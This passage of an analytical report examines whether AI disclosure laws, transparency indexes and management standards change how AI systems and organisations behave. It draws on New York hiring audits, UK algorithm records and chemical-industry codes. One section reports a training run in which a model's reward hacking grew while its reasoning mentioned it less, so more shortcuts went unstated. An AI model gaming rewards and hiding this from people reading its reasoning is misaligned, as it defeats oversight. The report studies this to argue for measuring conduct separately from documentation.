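| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

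### Why a missing notice proves little

These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If the bank gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and work experience 25%, the law applies. If the bank changes the weights to 35%, 40% and 25% and never uses the score to overrule its staff, the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same and the score may still determine who gets the job in many cases.

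Outsiders can't see those weights. Wright and colleagues therefore describe the result as "null compliance", meaning that a missing document doesn't reveal whether the employer had to publish it. They list seven possible explanations, which have different legal consequences:

| Why the students found nothing | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
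| It decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it was wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit but kept the results private | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not for the notice |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York. That employer had complied, but a search of its website would not have distinguished it from an employer that had ignored the law.

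Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. An impact ratio below 0.8 could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost much more than Local Law 144's penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In the published reports, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, would fail that test, and several of them had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, though this doesn't prove that employers hide bad results.

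In a longer search, from July 2023 to November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) found more reports, 44 in all, covering 116 bias audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, whereas an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure the rate of non-compliance either.

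The search took hundreds of hours because the city does not appear to keep a public collection of the audits. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results. The bank could do the same, and applicants would then be unable to compare audits to see whether its tool had become fairer.

Missing data can also make a published ratio misleading. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. It also rejects 20 people who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool would have advanced only 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often bring a tool below the four-fifths threshold.

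Combining different jobs in one audit can hide differences too. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for office jobs, and does the reverse for warehouse jobs. Overall it advances half of each group, a perfect impact ratio of 1.00, although the ratio for each type of job is 0.67.

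### What the enforcement agency missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. A job applicant can't easily complain about a tool that the employer never mentioned, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17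 potential problems in the same audits.

The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the difference is probably due to how carefully each side looked. But the 17 problems were potential violations, and one audit could contain several, so they don't show that half of the employers had broken the law. A review of published audits also could not detect employers that had published nothing.

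The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration would help with the main weakness of the website searches by letting an inspector see how much weight the bank gives to a score.

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. However, the department also handles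 pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of its new capacity will go to hiring tools.

### British algorithm records before and after the mandate

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies fill in a template for each tool, shows more clearly what happens when disclosure becomes compulsory. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reports 59 published records as of May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. So only about six existed in May 2024, more than two years after the standard's first version and a few months after it became mandatory.

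The total then continued to grow. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that there were more than 70, according to *Public Sector* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary answers. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that there were 125 by about April 2026. Another minister's answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament in November 2025, gave the figure as "over 36", which is consistent with the higher totals but was probably out of date.

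These are counts of published records. One department may publish ten and another none, so the totals don't show how many public bodies comply. The mandate covers all government departments, and other national bodies that provide public services or deal directly with the public. It applies to tools that interact directly with people or significantly influence decisions affecting the public.

The government also aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year. According to the OECD article, it succeeded. But the target left out the departments' associated public bodies, and it didn't cover tools that departments had overlooked. A department that used 15 relevant tools but identified only ten would fully comply by publishing ten records. As in New York, the organisation that has to disclose also decides what there is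 to disclose.

Members of Parliament have continued to press the government on this. One asked how public bodies could explain decisions made with proprietary models. The minister replied that suppliers must provide enough information for the records, with exemptions for commercially sensitive material. Another asked whether the government kept a register of its AI systems. In February 2026, the government referred to the published records and said the rollout was still in phases (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). In July 2026, the department in charge of the standard was still writing to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, about a recommendation in the committee's report on AI in government (Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026)).

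### Scoring the companies that build large models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows what the companies behind the largest AI models disclose mostly by choice, since no law requires them to satisfy it. A foundation model is a large model that other companies can adapt for many uses, such as the language model that summarises the bank's loan files. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, each describing a piece of information and what counts as disclosing it. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

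| Edition | Companies | Main source of information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public information | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Submitted reports for seven companies; researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that progress on transparency has reversed, but some of both the earlier sharp rise and the later fall came from the index's method. In 2024, companies could earn points by putting new information in the reports they wrote for the index, and did so for 16.6 indicators on average. That information became public, so the improvement was real, but it happened partly because researchers had spent months asking for it.

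For 2025 the researchers included Chinese companies for the first time and rewrote many of the indicators, adding more about how companies acquire data. A company's score could therefore fall without the company becoming more secretive. If it published the same documents in both years, but ten indicators it satisfied were replaced by ten it did not, it would lose ten points.

Comparing the same companies across years removes the effect of newcomers but not of new indicators. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which may explain much of its fall. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so their lower scores must come from the new indicators, less disclosure or both. The best evidence of a real decline is when a company stops publishing information it used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training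 compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained one of the three highest scorers.

The differences between companies in 2025 are more reliable, because the researchers scored every company on the same indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, but they may have been more open before they signed. Companies were generally least open about training data, computing power and how people use their models. So if the bank's software is built on a typical model, the supplier might know how the model did on tests but not whether the training data included anything like a loan file.

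### Showing developers a code of ethics

Counting published documents can't show whether a set of principles changes what people decide. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this in an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The experiment used ACM's general code for computing professionals, not its principles on algorithms.

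Participants imagined they had joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them the code. Everyone read 11 short dilemmas, including one based on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

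A result like this can rule out a large effect but not a small one. With about 50 professionals in each group, a standard test would miss a real difference of 20 percentage points on a single dilemma roughly half the time. In a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of those who did not. That 12-point gap could be due to the code or to chance.

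In some dilemmas, the code also could not have improved many answers. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office, and 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the code chose to stay late. Those students had also just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder about ethics rather than with no reminder at all.

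The researchers measured what people said they would do in a fictional company, where no manager was pushing them to finish and nobody would check their work. At the bank, a developer might behave better than in the experiment because an auditor will read the test results, or worse because a launch deadline is close. The study is good evidence that giving developers a code is not enough, but it didn't test a code that comes with training, audits or the risk of losing a job. Studies in other fields have had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present.

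One incidental finding may be more useful. None of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal would have built the cheating software, and students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to build it. Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so those who followed such news may have been more cautious anyway. Still, a bank could cheaply add real cases of unfair lending to its developers' training and see whether they raise more concerns.

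### Counting certificates

There appears to be no reliable public total for how many organisations have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which charts international certificate counts for 16 standards, leaves it out. The chart lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. ISO published the AI standard only in December 2023, so its absence from the 2024 figures is not evidence that organisations have ignored it.

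ISO (2025) did not publish ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for certifiers, until July 2025. Companies certified before then were assessed without that standard in place. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an accredited certificate in November 2024, and reports that it passed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings.

Even an accurate total would be hard to interpret, because a company with one certified product and a company that had certified everything would each add one to the count. Amazon's certificate covered four named services, so a bank that used a different Amazon service could not rely on it. There appears to be no public count for IEEE's 7000 series, which includes the standards on transparency and bias.

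### What separates high from low compliance

Three features seem to matter most: a rule that makes clear who has to comply, one public place for the evidence, and someone who checks.

| Case | Who decides whether the duty applies | Where the evidence appears | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Each employer | Each employer's website | A city department, mostly after complaints |
| UK algorithm records | Central government sets the rule; departments identify their tools | One public repository | The central digital team; Parliament asks questions |
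| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Nobody, as there is no duty | Reports collected by researchers | The researchers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Each organisation, unless a customer insists | No complete public list found | A certifier that the organisation hires |

The UK's voluntary standard came with a template and a public repository but produced hardly any records. The large increase came only after the government made the standard mandatory and set a deadline. New York had a mandate from the start, but employers could decide that it did not apply to them. The comparison suggests that a mandate needs a clear rule for when it applies, although four cases that differ in so many ways can't prove it. British departments also answer to ministers who wanted the records published, and they probably risk less by describing a tool than employers do by publishing evidence of discrimination.

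New York could make its trigger much clearer with little effort by requiring every large employer to file a short statement each year, even if only to say that it used no such tool. The city could then treat a missing statement as a breach and investigate a false one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend central repositories, standard formats and preservation of old audits, which would also have saved them most of the hundreds of hours they spent searching.

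A register omits any tool that goes unreported. New York City relies on its agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use, and it said that its March 2026 list was the longest so far. In August, City & State (2026) reported that the State Comptroller had drawn attention to this reliance. A longer list may mean that agencies have become more honest, or just that they use more AI. To find out which, someone has to visit a few agencies and compare the software they run with the list.

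The AI Act names creditworthiness checks as a high-risk use, so it will be clearer whether its rules apply to the bank's lending model than whether New York's rules apply to a hiring tool. The bank could not avoid the rules just by giving the score a weight of 35% instead of 40%. But New York's experience suggests that compliance will still depend heavily on how carefully the authorities check.

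## Do AI systems behave differently as a result?

Even perfect compliance would not prove that applicants get better decisions. Several things have to happen between the publication of a standard and a change in how a system treats people. At the bank, they might be these:

1. Adoption: the bank's software supplier decides to follow IEEE 7003.
2. Compliance: the supplier keeps a bias profile and fills it in honestly.
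3. Decisions: while working on the profile, the developers notice that very few past loans went to people under 21, and they collect more data.
4. System: the retrained model scores young applicants more accurately.
5. Outcomes: the bank wrongly refuses fewer of them.

The process can fail at any step. The supplier may complete the profile without changing the model, or the model may improve while loan officers continue to refuse young applicants. Even if 80% of the suppliers that reached each step got through it, only about 33 in every 100 would get through all five.

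Most research on AI standards concerns the early steps. The searches of employers' websites in New York tested compliance, and the experiment with ACM's code of ethics tested developers' decisions. To study the later steps, researchers have to test the system itself, preferably before and after the organisation adopts the standard. It is too early to do this for EN 18286 and the AI Act's high-risk rules.

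### Better organisations may adopt first

The main obstacle to measuring what a voluntary standard achieves is selection: careful organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that lenders with a certificate wrongly refuse 15% of good borrowers and lenders without one wrongly refuse 25%. The standard may not have caused any of this 10-point gap, because the certified lenders' rate may already have been 15% before they were certified.

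Comparing changes instead of levels removes part of the problem. Suppose the certified lenders improve from 15% to 13% over two years, and the others improve from 25% to 23%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(13 − 15) − (23 − 25) = 0

The standard made no difference in this example, because both groups improved by two points. The method still fails if the adopters would have improved faster anyway. A bank might hire a new head of risk who wants both a certificate and a better model, and the certificate would then appear to have caused the improvement.

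Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A lender with a poor record may seek a certificate to protect its reputation, which would make a useful standard look worthless. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to guess without data on adopters' earlier performance.

### Naming the companies that did badly

The clearest evidence that outside pressure can change an AI system comes from face analysis in 2018. An audit called Gender Shades had tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, and published separate error rates for men and women with lighter and darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported how the three companies' software performed on the same photographs in August 2018, along with results for Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

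All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Error fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7% and 30.4%, while overall error fell by between 5.72% and 8.3%. The two companies that the audit had not named did much worse. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's rates were 6.60% and 22.50%.

This is better evidence than a count of published documents because the researchers tested the products, but it has weaknesses as an experiment. The original audit had no results for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell whether they had also improved since then. The named companies knew which photographs the auditors had used and could have tuned their software to them. With only five companies, a single update that was already planned could considerably affect the comparison. The tests also stop at the fourth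 step, so they don't show whether the companies' customers went on to treat anyone differently.

The companies were responding to publicity rather than to a standard. They didn't have to adopt a policy, appoint anyone or keep a bias profile, but they faced a published number that customers and journalists could compare with a competitor's. A bias profile in the bank's files creates no such pressure unless somebody publishes its figures.

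### A code without penalties

Other industries have had voluntary standards for much longer, so researchers can follow the effects over many years. The US chemical industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to take part. The industry's reputation had suffered, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

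Responsible Care resembled a process standard for AI. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify what companies should achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could choose its own target and could in principle have complied by saving office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment that no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

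King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions data that US law required facilities to report, which covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each substance by its toxicity, because adding up the pounds would have counted mildly and highly toxic substances equally. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much more each facility emitted than expected for its size, its branch of the industry and the year.

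Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers, were larger or had well-known names. Members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, to remove any lasting difference between members and non-members, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison rests on limited data, however, because most companies were either members throughout the period or never joined. The results provide no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

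Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The same could happen with AI, since a bank that tests its model thoroughly will find more bias than one that barely tests it.

The programme may also have affected companies outside it. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would make the programme look useless even though it had reduced pollution.

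King and Lenox suggested that such schemes may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can investigate each company. Responsible Care tested part of that idea from 2005, when it began requiring members to obtain third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

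A statistically insignificant average doesn't rule out a small effect, or a large one at a few plants. But the findings give reason to doubt that certification will fix a weak code. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a certifier may confirm that a company follows its procedures without checking whether its targets are adequate.

### Management standards with better results

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is closer in form to ISO/IEC 42001 and has a more favourable record. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard has only weak monitoring and penalties. The result held after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance record,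 and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, also found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations in a sample of about 3,700 facilities. They argue that companies join such a "green club" for a reputation they could not get by taking the same measures alone. Reputation might also motivate the bank's supplier, provided customers can tell a meaningful certificate from an empty one.

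Several other studies found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance, so the favourable findings are not settled. The effect may also depend on which organisations seek certification. A heavily polluting factory might want a certificate mainly to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections, and then have little reason to change anything else.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the sales, employment and average earnings of those that survived grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

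Matching can only account for what researchers observe. A company that expects to grow may seek certification because new customers demand it, and no database records that expectation. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch describe a similar dispute over whether ISO 9001 improves companies' performance or, being too generic to do so, mainly signals good management. A signal might still help the bank choose a competent supplier, even though the supplier would have built the same model without the standard.

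In California, the clearest gains were in the companies' survival and growth, while the gains in safety were small. That is hardly a failure, since ISO 9001 is not a safety standard. But the results suggest that a management standard can benefit the company that adopts it without doing much for other people, which matters for loan applicants.

### Why the results differ

The studies test different parts of the chain, and most of them jump from adoption to an outcome without observing the steps between:

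| Study | What it compares | What outsiders examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and Buolamwini | Publicity and the later product | The product's errors | Large improvement at the named companies |
| King and Lenox | Membership and emissions | Nothing under the code | No faster improvement among members |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Compulsory certification and emissions | Compliance with the programme | No detectable effect |
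| Li and colleagues | Compulsory certification and accidents | Compliance with the programme | No detectable effect |
| Potoski and Prakash | ISO 14001 certification and emissions | The management system | Larger cuts at certified facilities |
| Levine and Toffel | ISO 9001 adoption and company outcomes | The management system | Better survival and growth; little change in injuries |

Outside checks can't explain the whole pattern, since ISO 14001 and the later version of Responsible Care both had them. The two also had different participants, and researchers studied them over different years and with different methods, so the contrast may not come from the standards at all.

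Regulators may explain some of the difference. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's own safety institute, which another scholar had judged highly successful. The institute twice showed the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators therefore had good reason to take the institute's advice seriously. Chemical companies also faced environmental regulators, so having a regulator is not enough unless it can see the assessment and use it.

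Another feature of the face-analysis case is that the auditors measured the product and published the result. Publishing results doesn't guarantee improvement either, because the chemical companies in Responsible Care also had to disclose their emissions. Still, an AI standard probably has a better chance of changing a lending model if someone outside the bank tests the model and can act on the results.

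The older evidence applies only partly to AI. Like ISO 14001, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that lets organisations set many of their own targets. But researchers can measure a factory's emissions in pounds, whereas they would first have to choose among conflicting measures of a lending model's fairness. A factory also keeps its equipment for years, while a bank's supplier could update its model the week after an audit. A yearly certificate may therefore be weaker evidence about the AI product people encounter.

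### Rewarding the account instead of the conduct

Many AI standards require organisations to describe what they do. A result from model training shows what can go wrong when pressure is applied to the description. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The researchers were interested in "reward hacking", where a model earns a high score through a shortcut, without doing the task properly. In a coding task, for example, it might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

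According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These figures imply that somebody who read only the reasoning could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. It would have mentioned 89 of them at first and 80 later, which looks like progress. The unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46. (Google measured features of the solutions and did not count shortcuts directly, so this is only a rough illustration.)

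Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it more likely that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though two runs are limited evidence.

A standard could create a similar incentive. If the bank's managers get a bonus when the bias profile contains no unresolved problems, they can earn it by fixing the model or by discouraging staff from recording problems. Employers in New York had a comparable reason not to disclose bias audits with bad results.

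This is only an analogy. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters towards whatever earns a higher score, whereas an organisation contains people with consciences, careers and legal duties, some of whom may report a false record. Auditors can also compare a bias profile with the test results behind it. A well-designed standard penalises an organisation for hiding a fault or failing to correct it, not for recording it. The analogy does support the view that researchers testing a standard should measure a system's conduct separately from the documents that describe it, because the documents can improve while the conduct gets worse.

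### A study that could settle the question

The strongest practical study design would combine staggered deadlines with repeated tests by outsiders. The AI Act's deadline for medical devices already falls eight months after its deadline for lending models, but comparing the two would reveal little because they differ in too many ways. Suppliers may also rush out models before December 2027 to qualify for the exemption for existing systems, and those that do may be the least careful.

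A financial regulator could get better evidence by randomizing when lenders adopt a standard. It could require 60 similar lenders to follow a logging and oversight standard, with 30 chosen at random to start a year before the rest. Careful lenders would then be about equally common in both groups.

Independent testers would send each lender made-up applications every three months, beginning a year before the first deadline. Some applications would include the credit report of someone with the same name but a different date of birth. Others would come in pairs that differ only in the postcode. The testers would record how often the lender caught the wrong report and how often the postcode changed the decision. They could also test the reasons given in refusal letters. If a lender cited high debts, they would resubmit the application with lower debts and see whether the lender approved it.

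Suppose the early group misses 30% of the wrong reports before the deadline and 18% a year later, while the late group goes from 30% to 26%. The standard would have reduced the error rate by 8 percentage points:

(18 − 30) − (26 − 30) = −8

Sixty lenders would probably be enough to detect an effect of that size. If the lenders' changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the estimate would be about 2.6 points. Detecting an effect of 3 points would require around 175 lenders in each group.

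The regulator could hold a second, separate draw to decide which lenders' test results it publishes straight away. That would help distinguish the effect of the standard from the effect of publicity, which no study of the face-analysis companies could do. The researchers should also inspect each lender's records and its list of changes to the model. If the records improved but the test results did not, the researchers could see whether developers had ignored the problems they recorded or tried and failed to fix them.

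The testers would have to write new applications for each round so that lenders couldn't tune their models to old ones. Shared suppliers are a more serious problem. If the same company sells a model to lenders in both groups and improves it for the early group, the late group gets the improvement too, and the study will underestimate the effect. The regulator could assign deadlines to suppliers instead of lenders, but there may be only a dozen suppliers, too few for the study to detect anything but a very large effect.
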